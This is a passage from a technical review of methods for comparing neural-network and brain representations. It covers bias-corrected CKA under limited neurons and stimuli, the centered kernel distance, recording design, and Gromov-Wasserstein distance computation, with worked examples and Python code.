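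*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) corrects the same loss using the main directions in which responses vary. In a small sample of neurons, the weaker directions mix with one another and no longer line up with those of the full population. The paper's method assumes that the population's eigenvalues fall off as a power law, estimates how fast, and uses this to infer the population's directions. In a simulation with a true score of 1, it gave values close to 1 from about 20 neurons. However, the result depends on the assumed power law, which the pair-based correction doesn't need. The method also estimates the full population's naive CKA for the stimuli shown, so it doesn't correct the inflation caused by having few stimuli.

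Kang and colleagues warn that recording few neurons can reverse the ranking of two models. Their constructed example has 30 neurons and uses SVCCA, which compares only the ten strongest directions of each system and weights them equally. When few neurons are recorded, a model's score falls more if it matches the brain in the weaker of these directions than if it matches in the stronger ones. The problem is less serious for CKA because the brain contributes the same factor to every model's score, so only chance can reverse the ranking.

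### Two monkeys and two networks

Chun and colleagues tested the correction on recordings that Papale and colleagues made from two macaques looking at photographs. One animal had 1,046 electrodes and the other 960, spread across V1, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects. Each electrode picked up the combined firing of nearby neurons.

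The first test compared two separate sets of electrodes from the same region of the same animal, where the true score should be 1 on average. With 2,000 images, the naive and stimulus-corrected scores were almost equal and far too low, though they rose with every electrode added. The stimulus-and-neuron-corrected score was close to 1 even with few electrodes.

This is good evidence that the correction handles missing neurons, but weak evidence that it handles noise, because both sets of electrodes recorded the same presentations. If the animal became more alert during one image and the whole region fired more, both sets would record the increase, and the comparison would count it as agreement.

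The comparison between the two animals doesn't have this problem. Its corrected scores were about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT, and they depended little on the number of electrodes. If we take these scores at face value, the two monkeys arrange images similarly in V1 and much less similarly in IT.

Noise may cause some of the drop. Chun and colleagues also compared repeated presentations of the same 100 images within one animal, and IT was clearly less consistent than V1 or V4. Noise that is independent at each electrode can't explain this, because it affects only self-pairs, which the correction leaves out. The likely cause is fluctuations shared by many electrodes, or responses that drift between presentations. Shared fluctuations within each animal would also lower the score between animals, so 0.3 may understate how alike the two IT regions are.

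The scores between animals give a standard for judging networks. Chun and colleagues compared ResNet18 and CORnet-S with the same recordings, using 1,000 images. Under all three versions of CKA, early layers matched V1 best and late layers matched IT best. The networks' raw scores were lower for IT than for V1, but the agreement between animals falls by a similar factor. A network that scores 0.25 with IT is far below a perfect 1 but close to a second monkey's 0.3. Relative to the agreement between animals, Chun and colleagues find the networks about equally close to all three regions.

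The standard somewhat favors the networks. Trial noise from both animals lowers the score between two monkeys, but only the monkey's noise lowers its score with a network, because networks have no trial noise. The researchers also picked the best of many network layers for each region, whereas the other monkey has only one IT. With only two animals, we can't estimate how much the agreement between animals varies.

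The choice of estimator made little difference for V1 but a large difference for V4 and IT. In those two regions, the older scores were still rising when the analysis included every available electrode. Ranking regions by stimulus-corrected CKA would therefore have exaggerated how much worse the networks match IT.

The correction can also reverse a conclusion. Chun and colleagues used CKA to test whether a region represents two object categories differently. They put electrodes in the rows and images in the columns, so the columns were undersampled because each category had few images. The older corrected score suggested that V1 separates the categories. With both corrections, the score in V1 was near 1 for every pair of categories, so there was no sign that V1 represents them differently.

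### What the stimulus correction fixes

Murphy and colleagues concluded from tests with random numbers that stimulus-corrected CKA no longer depends on the number of neurons or voxels. Chun and colleagues object that these tests only cover the case where the true CKA is zero. Missing neurons multiply the true score by a factor below 1, which leaves a score of zero unchanged, so tests with random numbers can't detect this error.

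Chun and colleagues are right about this, and their split-half test shows the error directly. The main findings of Murphy and colleagues still hold, because a score that is clearly above zero remains above zero after shrinking. Comparisons between regions of different sizes are less reliable. If the 839 voxels in V1 and the 60 in the left fusiform face area were samples from larger populations with γ = 300, V1's measured score with a network would be 86% of its true score, and the face area's would be 41%.

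### A distance with an unbiased estimate

Even with both corrections, CKA keeps a small bias. Xiong and colleagues prove that no method of estimating CKA is unbiased in every case, using an example with only two kinds of neuron. All neurons in one system respond to stimuli in the same way, while in the other system a share p respond that way and the rest share a second response uncorrelated with the first. The true CKA is p/√(p² + (1 − p)²). Recording some neurons from the second system gives information about p only through the number that are of the first kind. The average of any estimate based on that number is a polynomial in p. The true CKA is not a polynomial in p, so the average estimate can't equal it for every p.

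The remaining bias matters little in practice. A researcher with several independent recordings can reduce it further by averaging the HSIC values and computing CKA once from those averages, instead of averaging the CKA scores from each recording.

Xiong and colleagues use the proof to motivate a different measure, the centered kernel distance (CKD). Its square is

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 × HSIC(K, L),

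with each kernel matrix divided by its number of columns. This is the average squared difference between the two centered kernels over pairs of stimuli. There is no division by an estimated quantity, so unbiased estimates of the three terms add up to an unbiased estimate of CKD². The first two terms need both corrections and the third only the stimulus correction. As with other unbiased estimates, the result can be slightly negative when the true distance is near zero.

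They also prove a limit on how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. With M stimuli and with Nx and Ny neurons in the two systems, write ε = 1/M + 1/Nx + 1/Ny. Then

variance < C × (CKD² × ε + ε²).

The constant C depends on how far single neurons' responses stray from their own averages. It doesn't have to grow with the number of dimensions along which the stimuli can vary. Comparing two populations therefore doesn't take exponentially more images as that number rises, unlike estimating how one neuron responds to every possible image. The first term shrinks to zero as the two systems become identical, so small distances are easier to estimate.

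Effective dimensionality still matters because the bound is on absolute error. For neurons with variance 1 and γ = 300, a system's true HSIC with itself is only 1/300, so an error of 0.003 would be nearly as large as the HSIC itself. The proof also gives a very loose value for C, so the bound shows how fast the error shrinks but not how large it is in a given experiment. To estimate its size, Xiong and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means recomputing the distance many times on stimuli and neurons drawn at random from the data. The bootstrap becomes unreliable when the distance is close to zero, and they suggest a permutation test instead.

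### Equal numbers of stimuli and neurons

Because of the form of ε, their main advice is to keep the numbers of stimuli and neurons about equal. Suppose a researcher compares a fully known network to 200 recorded neurons. With 200 images, 1/M + 1/N is 0.0100. It falls to 0.0055 with 2,000 images, but only to 0.0051 with 20,000. Reducing it much further requires more neurons.

Equal numbers of neurons and stimuli are best when a neuron and a stimulus cost the same, which is rare. If each additional neuron costs c times as much as an additional stimulus, the sum 1/M + 1/N is smallest for a given budget when there are √c times as many stimuli as neurons. For example, if a neuron costs a hundred times as much as a stimulus, it is best to use ten stimuli per neuron.

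Xiong and colleagues found that the error of CKD followed the pattern in random networks, trained networks and the recordings from the two macaques. They also ranked the distances among four networks and six monkey brain regions. Samples with roughly equal numbers of images and neurons recovered the ranking about as well as samples with ten times more of one and slightly fewer of the other. The error of CKA was much less regular, so for CKA the advice is only a rule of thumb.

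CKD has a serious drawback for comparing networks with brains: it depends on the scale of the responses. The cat, dog and truck example has a naive CKA of 1. After dividing by the numbers of columns, the two systems' HSICs with themselves are 2.5 and 90, and the HSIC between them is 15, so CKD² is 2.5 + 90 − 2 × 15 = 62.5. Measuring the brain in different units would change this result. One could first rescale each system so that its HSIC with itself is 1, but CKD² would then equal 2 − 2 × CKA, which again requires dividing by an estimate.

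In the ranking test, CKD recovered its own full-data ranking from small samples better than CKA did, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that differences in scale carry useful information. That is plausible for two brain regions recorded with the same equipment. But the difference in scale between an electrode's voltage and a network's activations is largely arbitrary, and a measure can rank systems consistently even when the ranking is based on an arbitrary difference. CKA with both corrections is therefore the better choice for comparing a network with a brain.

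### When one presentation is not enough

A neuron's response varies between presentations of the same image. If this noise is independent across neurons, it adds only to pairs of a neuron with itself, so the neuron correction already removes its effect on the average score and one presentation per image is enough.

However, neurons in the same region often fluctuate together. This shared noise also affects pairs of different neurons, so the neuron correction doesn't remove it, and CKA is usually too low. Xiong and colleagues show that the resulting bias in CKD can be positive or negative, and that recording more neurons or showing more stimuli doesn't reduce it. Averaging over L presentations shrinks the largest part of the bias only in proportion to 1/L.

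Two presentations of each stimulus are enough to remove this bias from HSIC completely. Whenever the calculation multiplies the responses of two neurons, it uses one neuron's response from the first presentation and the other's from the second. The noise in the two presentations is independent, so it cancels on average. The brain's self term becomes the HSIC between a kernel matrix from the first presentations and one from the second, again excluding the pairs of a neuron with itself. A network without noise doesn't need this correction, and if the two systems are brains recorded separately, only their self terms need it.

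Presenting each image twice is less wasteful than it seems. Suppose a session allows 10,000 presentations and the array records 300 neurons. Showing 5,000 images twice instead of 10,000 images once raises 1/M + 1/N by only 3%, because most of that sum comes from the small number of neurons. The split adds some variance, but it removes a bias that showing more images would not.

### Do the corrections apply to voxels?

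A voxel averages the activity of many thousands of neurons, so it is not a randomly chosen neuron. Whether the neuron correction makes sense for fMRI depends on what the researcher wants to study.

One possible target is the region as measured by fMRI. If the analysis includes all 60 voxels of a region, it needs no correction for unrecorded voxels. If it includes only some of them, the missing voxels matter in much the same way as missing neurons. The dimensionality paper by Chun and colleagues provides some evidence for this. When they drew random subsets of voxels from human IT, their corrected estimate of γ hardly changed with the number of voxels, just as it hardly changed with the number of neurons in mice and monkeys. They did not run the same test for CKA, and their CKA results come only from electrodes.

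The other possible target is the region's neurons. The formula would still work if each voxel were a random mixture of neurons with positive and negative weights, which is how Kang and colleagues model recording. But a voxel sums neurons with mostly positive weights. In an average of 10,000 neurons, the signal they all share keeps its full size, while the parts that are independent from neuron to neuron shrink a hundredfold. Averaging therefore stretches some directions relative to others, and CKA is sensitive to this. Differences between images that appear only in the fine-scale pattern of activity across neurons may be missing from every voxel, and no correction for sample size can recover them.

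Voxels also share noise, because head movement and breathing affect many of them at once and neighbouring voxels share blood vessels. Leaving out self-pairs doesn't remove this shared noise, so splitting the calculation across two presentations matters more for fMRI than for electrodes. For a whole region, the sensible score is stimulus-corrected CKA with the brain's self term split in this way, interpreted as describing voxels.

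### Planning a recording

1. Decide whether the comparison is about a region's neurons or its measured voxels, and whether the scale of the responses means anything. If it doesn't, use CKA.
2. Run a pilot with two presentations per stimulus and estimate γ with the bias-corrected method, which also has a two-presentation version. Don't use the γ of the raw data.
3. Work out the loss for the number of neurons you can record. Against a complete network, keeping 90% of the true score without a neuron correction takes about 4.3 × γ neurons, or 1,300 when γ is 300. Between two sampled brains it takes 9 × γ neurons in each, or 2,700. With fewer, plan to use the neuron correction.
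4. Show at least as many different stimuli as there are neurons. Go well beyond that only if stimuli are much cheaper than neurons.
5. Show each stimulus twice, unless the pilot shows that the noise is nearly independent between neurons.
6. Recompute the corrected score on random halves of the neurons and of the stimuli. If its average shifts, something other than sample size is affecting it, such as a few neurons with very high variance. If the average holds but single values scatter widely, increase whichever of the two numbers is smaller.

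## Computing the Gromov-Wasserstein distance

Unlike CKA, the Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance doesn't use the stimulus labels. It extends optimal transport, which began as the problem of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with as little work as possible.

### From optimal transport to GW

Suppose each of P stimuli has a weight of 1/P in the network and the same weight in the brain. A coupling Γ is a table showing how much of each stimulus's weight in the network goes to each stimulus in the brain. No entry is negative, and every row and column adds up to 1/P. For three stimuli, the coupling that matches each stimulus with itself has 1/3 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere. The uniform coupling has 1/9 in every entry, so it weights all matches equally.

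Ordinary optimal transport also needs a cost c(i,k) for matching stimulus i in one system with stimulus k in the other. It finds the coupling Γ with the lowest total cost, Σ c(i,k)Γ(i,k). There is no distance between a pattern over 2,000 network units and a pattern over 1,500 voxels, so the obvious cost, the distance between the two response patterns, is unavailable.

GW gets around this by putting the cost on pairs of matches. If i goes to k and j goes to l, the distance between i and j in the network should equal the distance between k and l in the brain. The GW distance is the smallest total violation of this rule:

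GW = min over Γ of Σ (D(i,j) − D′(k,l))² × Γ(i,k) × Γ(j,l).

D is the network's table of distances and D′ is the brain's. The sum runs over all i and j in the network and all k and l in the brain. It weights each mismatch between D(i,j) and D′(k,l) by Γ(i,k) × Γ(j,l), which is large only if the coupling matches both i with k and j with l.

Written like this, the sum has P⁴ terms, or about 12 trillion for 1,854 stimuli. Liang and Yang (2026), in *A Provably Convergent and Practical Algorithm for Gromov–Wasserstein Optimal Transport*, show the standard way to shorten it. Multiplying out the square gives one part that depends only on D, one that depends only on D′, and

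−2 × Σ D(i,j) × D′(k,l) × Γ(i,k) × Γ(j,l).

Only this last part depends on the coupling, so minimising the mismatch means maximising an agreement, which is high when large distances in one system are matched to large distances in the other. Computing the agreement takes two matrix products, DΓD′, followed by an entry-by-entry product with Γ. For 1,854 stimuli, this takes almost a thousand times less computation.

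Rescaling all of the brain's distances changes the GW value but not the best coupling. For example, multiplying the distances by ten multiplies every coupling's agreement in the shortened form by ten, which leaves the order of the couplings unchanged.

### Three stimuli in the wrong places

Here is a case with three stimuli in which GW and CKA disagree completely.

| Pair | Model distance | Brain distance |
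|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 3 |
| A–C | 2 | 2 |
| B–C | 3 | 1 |

Both systems place the stimuli on a line, with the middle one at a distance of 1 from one neighbour and 2 from the other. In the model the order is B, A, C, and in the brain it is B, C, A. There are six ways to match the stimuli one to one:

| A, B, C in the model go to | Cost |
|---|---|
| C, B, A | 0 |
| B, C, A | 4/9 |
| C, A, B | 4/9 |
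| B, A, C | 12/9 |
| A, C, B | 12/9 |
| A, B, C (the true labels) | 16/9 |

Swapping A and C makes all three distances agree, so GW is zero. Matching by the true labels is the worst of the six options. The A–B and B–C distances each differ by 2, so their squared differences are 4. Each pair counts twice with a weight of 1/9, which gives a total of 4 × 4/9 = 16/9.

Measures that use the labels show no similarity. The correlation between the two lists of distances is −1. For stimuli on a line, naive linear CKA is the squared correlation between their positions in the two representations, which here is (−1/7)² ≈ 0.02. Randomly shuffling the labels would give an average CKA of 0.5.

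A GW distance of zero therefore means that the two shapes match, though the same stimuli may occupy different places in them. If A is a face and C is a truck, the brain has the truck where the model has the face, so these data show that the model doesn't treat faces and trucks as the brain does. The GW distance alone doesn't show this difference, but the coupling does, because it matches A with C and C with A.

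### When zero means the same shape

Mémoli's condition for a GW of zero is that some matching preserves all weights and distances. It covers systems with true distances, but when both systems have the same number of equally weighted stimuli, it also applies to any other kind of dissimilarity, including averaged human ratings that break the triangle inequality. By a theorem of Birkhoff, the nonzero entries of any coupling between such systems include a complete one-to-one matching. If the total cost is zero, any two matches with nonzero weight preserve the dissimilarity between their stimuli, so this one-to-one matching preserves all of the dissimilarities.

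When the numbers or weights differ, the condition still applies if no two different stimuli have a distance of zero, as Houry, Feydy and Vialard state in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* (2026). Otherwise a weaker rule holds, in which two stimuli that a system doesn't distinguish at all count the same as one stimulus with their combined weight. *The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between networks and stable network invariants* (2018) proves this rule for arbitrary tables.

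A true metric must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two systems is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Mémoli proved that GW satisfies this inequality when the distances within each system are true distances. According to *Gromov-Wasserstein-like Distances in the Gaussian Mixture Models Space* (2023), the inequality also holds when they are powers of true distances, such as squared Euclidean distances.

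However, the metric is the square root of the sum above, as defined in *Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenters* (Díaz Martín, Medri and Murphy, 2025). Studies of brains and models usually report the sum itself. Suppose three systems each have two stimuli, which are 1 apart in the first system, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. The sum is 0.5 between neighbouring systems but 2 between the outer two, which breaks the triangle inequality. The square roots, 0.71 and 1.41, satisfy it. Taking the root doesn't change which coupling is best, but anyone who clusters or maps many systems by their GW values should take it first.

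### CKA maximised over relabellings

CKA compares two systems under the true labels. One could instead try every relabelling of the stimuli in one system and keep the highest CKA. *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès et al., October 2026), a paper about matching images to text without any known pairs, proves that this maximization is a GW problem.

Relabelling reorders the rows and columns of one kernel matrix, which leaves its HSIC with itself unchanged. The denominator of CKA is therefore the same for every relabelling. The numerator is the sum of K(i,j) × L(k,l), where i goes to k and j goes to l. This is the agreement from the GW formula, with centered kernels in place of distances. If both centered kernel matrices are scaled to length 1, the two quantities are linked by

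GW = 2 × (1 − best CKA) / P².

The result has three conditions:

- Both systems have the same number of equally weighted stimuli, and each stimulus goes to exactly one other. For linear kernels the second part costs nothing. The agreement is then a convex function of the coupling, so a one-to-one matching always reaches its highest value.
- The score is naive linear CKA.
- The kernels are centered. With uncentered kernels, Schnaus and colleagues find an extra term that depends on the row sums of the two matrices. It is zero if every column of the response matrix has a mean of zero, and small if the means are close to zero.

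Most GW studies use distances rather than kernels, which makes the link to CKA looser. With squared Euclidean distances, the agreement between distances is four times the agreement between kernels, plus a term that favors pairing stimuli whose responses are equally far from the average response. The distance and kernel versions can therefore give different matchings.

Ordinary CKA can be far below the best CKA over relabellings, as in the three-stimulus example, where they are 0.02 and 1. But a high CKA under the true labels makes a search without labels more likely to succeed. Schnaus and colleagues grouped images and captions into 30 clusters each, matched the clusters by maximising CKA, and refined the result. They measured success by where the true partner ranked among all candidates, from 0 for first place to 0.5 for random matching. The average over 21 pairs of vision and language models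 was 0.154, compared with 0.0006 for CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image–caption pairs. Matching by shape alone therefore ranked the true partner better than chance on average, but rarely first. CKA on correctly paired data strongly predicted which pairs of models did well.

### Searching for the best coupling

Ninety-three stimuli have about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one matchings, and no known method finds the best coupling quickly in every case. Researchers therefore run an approximate search many times. Neuroscience studies mostly follow the recipe of Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, who compared people's judgments of 93 colours with those of language models:

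1. Compute a distance table for each system.
2. Rescale each table to run from 0 to 1.
3. Choose a regularisation strength ε and a random starting coupling.
4. Update the coupling until it stops changing.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for several hundred values of ε.
6. Compute the GW sum for every coupling found, without the regularisation, and keep the coupling with the lowest value.

The distance chosen in step 1 determines which differences count. Cosine distance ignores the overall strength of a response, while Euclidean distance includes it. Squaring the distances gives more weight to stimuli that are far apart, so the matching depends more on coarse structure and outliers, as Houry and colleagues point out. The two systems can use different kinds of distance. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues,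 2025) used cosine distances for networks. For people, it fitted an embedding to their choices of the odd one out among three objects, then built the table from dot products in that embedding.

**Rescaling.** Rescaling the distances changes the GW value and, when regularisation is used, also the effect of a given ε. If the distances are divided by the largest one, a single outlying stimulus shrinks all the others and with them the GW value, which makes values from different pairs of systems hard to compare. The GW objective at the uniform coupling is a useful reference and can be computed without a search. In the three-stimulus example, it is 24/9 before rescaling.

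**Regularisation.** The search minimises the GW sum minus ε × H(Γ), where H(Γ) = −Σ Γ(i,k) log Γ(i,k) is the entropy of the coupling. Entropy is highest for the uniform coupling, so a large ε spreads each stimulus's weight over many others. A small ε gives a sharper coupling but makes the search more likely to stop at a poor local minimum. The right value isn't known in advance, so studies try many. Kawakita and colleagues tried 500 values between 0.0001 and 0.1, as did *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*. Takahashi and colleagues tried 500 between 0.0001 and 0.001.

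**Updates.** Each update treats the current coupling as fixed and uses it to score every possible match. The score S(i,k) is an entry of DΓD′. It is high if stimulus i's distances to the others resemble k's distances to the stimuli currently matched with them. The new coupling is

Γ(i,k) = u(i) × exp(4 × S(i,k)/ε) × v(k).

Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the factors u and v by rescaling every row to add up to 1/P, then every column, and repeating until the row and column sums are all correct. This solves an ordinary regularised transport problem. The whole method solves a series of these easy problems instead of the original hard one.

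Houry and colleagues show that these updates can jump back and forth between couplings without settling when ε is small. They also prove that this can't happen for distances that are conditionally of negative type, for which every update improves the objective. This class includes Euclidean distance, its square, and cosine distance, which is half the squared Euclidean distance between patterns scaled to length 1. Averaged human ratings may not belong to this class.

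**Restarts.** Even when the updates settle, they can settle on a bad coupling. Suppose the search for the three-stimulus example starts from the true labels, with almost no regularisation. Multiplied by 3, the scores are:

| Model stimulus | Brain A | Brain B | Brain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 7 |

The true labels score 7 + 6 + 7 = 20, while swapping A and C scores only 1 + 6 + 9 = 16, so the search stays at the true labels, the worst of the six matchings. Starting from the uniform coupling works better here. The score for pairing a model stimulus with a brain stimulus is then proportional to the product of their total distances to the other stimuli. These totals are 3, 4 and 5 for A, B and C in the model and 5, 4 and 3 in the brain. Pairing 5 with 5, 4 with 4 and 3 with 3 gives the highest total score, so the search finds the swap in one step.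 No single start is reliable on real data, which is why random restarts are used.

The entropy term must be removed before comparing solutions to select the best one, because it favours blurred couplings by an amount that depends on ε. Houry and colleagues note that the term also introduces a bias, so the regularised distance from a system to itself isn't zero. For distances of negative type, they prove that subtracting half of each system's regularised distance to itself makes this self-distance zero, though with a large ε even different shapes can then have a distance of zero.

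The selection doesn't use the labels, so they can still be used to test the result. The selected value is only an upper bound on the true GW distance, since a better coupling may exist. Mémoli derived lower bounds that are quick to compute. One is computed by sorting all the distances within each system and comparing the two sorted lists. If the lower bound is close to the selected value, that value is nearly optimal. If the bound is much lower, which can happen when different shapes have similar lists of distances, it doesn't show whether the selected value is near the optimum.

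In Python, the whole search looks like this:

```
import numpy as np
from scipy.special import logsumexp

def balance(S, steps=100):            # Sinkhorn, in logarithms
    n = len(S)
    for _ in range(steps):
        S = S - logsumexp(S, axis=1, keepdims=True) - np.log(n)
        S = S - logsumexp(S, axis=0, keepdims=True) - np.log(n)
    return np.exp(S)

def gw_search(D, E, tries=500):       # D and E are distance tables
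    rng, n = np.random.default_rng(0), len(D)
    D, E = D / D.max(), E / E.max()
    best, best_G = np.inf, None
    for eps in np.geomspace(1e-4, 1e-1, tries):
        G = balance(np.log(rng.random((n, n))))
        for _ in range(50):
            G = balance(4 * D @ G @ E / eps)
        p, q = G.sum(axis=1), G.sum(axis=0)
        cost = p @ D**2 @ p + q @ E**2 @ q - 2 * ((D @ G @ E) * G).sum()
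        if cost < best and abs(n * p - 1).max() < 0.01:
            best, best_G = cost, G
    return best, best_G
```

The last condition rejects couplings whose rows don't yet add up to 1/P, which happens when Sinkhorn's algorithm needs more steps. The function is slow, so it suits small examples more than real data.

### Matching rates

Only after the search has found a coupling are the labels used to check whether it pairs each stimulus with itself. The top-1 matching rate is the share of stimuli i for which the largest entry in row i of the coupling is in column i. With the function above, it is `(best_G.argmax(axis=1) == np.arange(n)).mean()`. In the three-stimulus example, only B is paired with itself, so the rate is 1/3 even though the GW distance is zero.

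A random one-to-one matching of P stimuli pairs one stimulus correctly on average, whatever the value of P. The chance level is therefore 1/P, which is 1.08% for 93 colours and 0.05% for 1,854 objects.

The category matching rate counts a stimulus as correct if its largest entry belongs to any stimulus of the same category, so a dog matched to a cat counts if both are in "animal". A network can score near chance on single items and well above chance on categories, which means its coarse structure resembles the brain's but its fine structure doesn't. Chance is higher than for single items. It is the sum of the squares of each category's share of the stimuli, which is 5% for 20 equal categories and more for 20 unequal ones.

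Both rates use only the largest entry in each row, so they ignore how decisive the match is. A row with 51% of its weight on the right stimulus counts the same as one with 99%. A near miss counts as a failure in the top-1 rate, and a tiny change in the coupling can turn it into a success.

Because the top-1 rate varies so much, Takahashi and colleagues report both the rate for the coupling with the lowest GW value and the highest rate among all 500 couplings. The second rate uses the labels to choose the coupling, so it needs a higher chance level, which they simulated by repeatedly taking the best of 500 random couplings. The best of 500 typically matches about five objects correctly instead of one, which raises chance for 1,854 objects from 0.05% to about 0.3%. The second rate shows that the solutions included a good matching, but someone without the labels couldn't have identified it.

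### The GWTune toolbox

*Unsupervised Alignment in Neuroscience* (Takeda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) provides GWTune, software for the whole procedure. It uses the Python libraries POT for the updates and Optuna for choosing ε. Optuna can sample new values of ε near those that have given low GW values, which wastes fewer runs than a fixed grid.

The Oizumi Lab's *Toolbox for Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport (GWTune)* includes tutorials on human similarity judgments of 93 colours and 1,854 objects, recordings from mouse visual cortex, and two image-recognition networks. It runs on an ordinary processor, though a graphics card helps when there are many stimuli.

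Takeda and colleagues recommend looking at the coupling as well as its score, because different kinds of correspondence produce different patterns in it. When the stimuli are sorted by category, a one-to-one correspondence appears as a sharp diagonal, while a match between groups appears as blocks along the diagonal. A shifted correspondence, where every stimulus is matched to a neighbour of its true partner, appears as a line beside the diagonal. Its top-1 rate would be zero even though the two systems have closely related structures.

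### Fused and unbalanced versions

GW uses only distances within each system. If the two systems also share some features, a fused version can use both the distances and the features. Ordinary GW also requires all of each stimulus's weight to be matched, even if the stimulus has no counterpart in the other system. *The Unbalanced Gromov Wasserstein Distance* points out that this makes the matching sensitive to outliers, and replaces the fixed row and column totals of the matching matrix with a penalty for departing from them.

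Thual, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning individual brains with Fused Unbalanced Gromov-Wasserstein*, combine the two ideas to align the cortical surfaces of different people. The points they match are places on the cortex, not stimuli, and the distances run along the cortical surface. The shared features are each place's responses to the same set of tasks. Their objective adds up four terms:

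- (1 − α) × the feature mismatch, Σ ‖F(i) − F′(k)‖² Γ(i,k), where F(i) lists the responses at place i in one brain and F′(k) those at place k in the other.
- α × the GW sum, which penalises matches that distort distances along the cortex.
- ρ × a penalty on row and column totals that differ from the original weights. A high ρ forces everything to find a match, while a low ρ lets a region shrink, grow or go unmatched.
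- ε × a regularisation term that speeds up the search.

They tested the method on 12 people with about 400 fMRI maps each, covering tasks from movement to mathematics. After fitting the alignment on 326 of the maps, they measured the correlation between different people's responses on 30 held-out maps. The average correlation rose from 0.258 with standard anatomical alignment to 0.356 with this method. This is a stronger test than a low GW value because the held-out maps were not used to find the coupling. Software for the method is available as *Fused Unbalanced Gromov-Wasserstein for Python*.

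A network and a brain rarely share features, so the fused version is less useful when the points are stimuli. One could use the stimulus categories as features, but the category matching rate would then no longer be a test of the alignment. The unbalanced version is easier to justify, for example when a few images contain artefacts that affect only one system. The matching rate then needs a rule for stimuli with almost no transported weight, because their largest entry in the transport plan is not very informative.

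### Faster solvers

Standard solvers store full distance tables, and the time for each update grows with the cube of the number of stimuli. Houry and colleagues reduce both the memory and the time needed for distances of negative type. They show that for these distances, the best coupling can be found by solving an ordinary transport problem once the right linear map between two feature spaces is known. Their solver alternates between improving the map and improving the coupling, without storing a full table.

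On a laptop, the standard entropic solver took 81 seconds for shapes with 4,000 points and ran out of memory at 25,000. Their fastest solver took 2 seconds for 4,000 points and about 6 minutes for 177,000. Few brain experiments have that many stimuli, but the speed is just as useful for rerunning the solver from different starting points. At 4,000 stimuli, 500 runs would take 17 minutes instead of 11 hours.

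The shortcut depends on describing each system with few dimensions. Houry and colleagues used 20, which covered 80% to 90% of the variance for their three-dimensional shapes. A brain region with an effective dimensionality of 300 would lose most of its structure if reduced to 20 dimensions. Their exact version doesn't reduce the dimensions and takes 16 seconds for 4,000 points, which is still five times faster than the standard solver.

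Liang and Yang remove the entropy term instead. Their solver takes a step that improves the agreement, then moves to the nearest table with the right row and column totals. They prove that it converges even if the second move is only approximate. The resulting couplings are sparse, with most entries exactly zero, so there is no blur to tune. The proof only guarantees reaching a point where small changes bring no first-order improvement, which may not be the best coupling overall, so restarts are still necessary.

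Two other methods are faster but inexact. *Min Generalized Sliced Gromov Wasserstein* (2026) trains a function that assigns each point a number, then matches the points by sorting these numbers. *Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov–Wasserstein Learning* (2026) draws many small random subsets from each system and compares the distributions of their distance tables. This approximates the GW distance without searching for a coupling between the full sets of stimuli, so it doesn't give a matching rate.

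## How sample size, dimensionality and noise affect the Gromov-Wasserstein distance

Besides the shapes of the two systems, the number of stimuli, the dimensionality of the responses, the rescaling and the measurement noise all affect the GW value, because they change the distance tables given to the solver. The value also depends on the software. CAJAL's *Variants of Gromov-Wasserstein* defines the distance as half the square root of the GW sum, while the Python Optimal Transport library reports the sum itself. A coupling that scores 0.1 in CAJAL would therefore score 0.04 in Python Optimal Transport. All values below are sums.

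### Too few stimuli

The stimuli in an experiment usually stand for a much larger set, such as all photographs of objects. Zhang, Goldfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Distances*, worked out how far a GW value computed from samples can be from the value for the full sets. With n stimuli drawn independently for each system and squared Euclidean distances, the expected error is at most a constant times

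n^(−2/max(d, 4)),

where d is the smaller of the two systems' dimensionalities. (When d is exactly 4, there is an extra factor of log n.) They also proved that the error really shrinks this slowly for some pairs of systems.

The exponent comes from the gaps between sampled points. Two independent samples contain different stimuli, so each point has to be matched to a neighbour of its true partner. In d dimensions, the nearest of n points is typically about n^(−1/d) away, and squaring this distance gives the rate n^(−2/d). In fewer than four dimensions, the ordinary error of an average, 1/√n, is larger and sets the rate instead.

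| Stimuli | Error in 3 dimensions | Error in 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

These numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. They leave out the constant, which depends on the dimensionality and the range of the responses, so they can be used to see how the error shrinks down a column but not to compare columns. Halving the error takes four times as many stimuli in 3 dimensions and about a thousand times as many in 20 dimensions.

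Because d is the smaller of the two dimensionalities, comparing three-dimensional colour judgments with a layer of 2,000 units has the three-dimensional rate. Rioux, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Gromov-Wasserstein Duality*, cite later work showing that the rate adapts to the data's intrinsic dimension, which can be far below the number of units.

Most neuroscience studies don't square the distances. Leung, Okada and Wong (2026), in *Sample Complexity for the 2-Gromov-Wasserstein Distance*, proved the same rate for plain Euclidean distances. Kato and Wang (2025), in *Convergence of empirical Gromov-Wasserstein distance*, extended the original result to unbounded responses, such as Gaussian ones. They also showed that the error can shrink arbitrarily slowly if extreme responses are too common. The GW sum squares the squared distances again, so the influence of a single outlying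 stimulus grows with the fourth power of its distance from the others.

Kato and Wang show that above four dimensions, no other way of estimating GW does much better in the worst case, so a better formula can't, in general, remove the need for more stimuli. The centered kernel distance is easier to estimate because the exponents in its variance bound don't depend on dimensionality.

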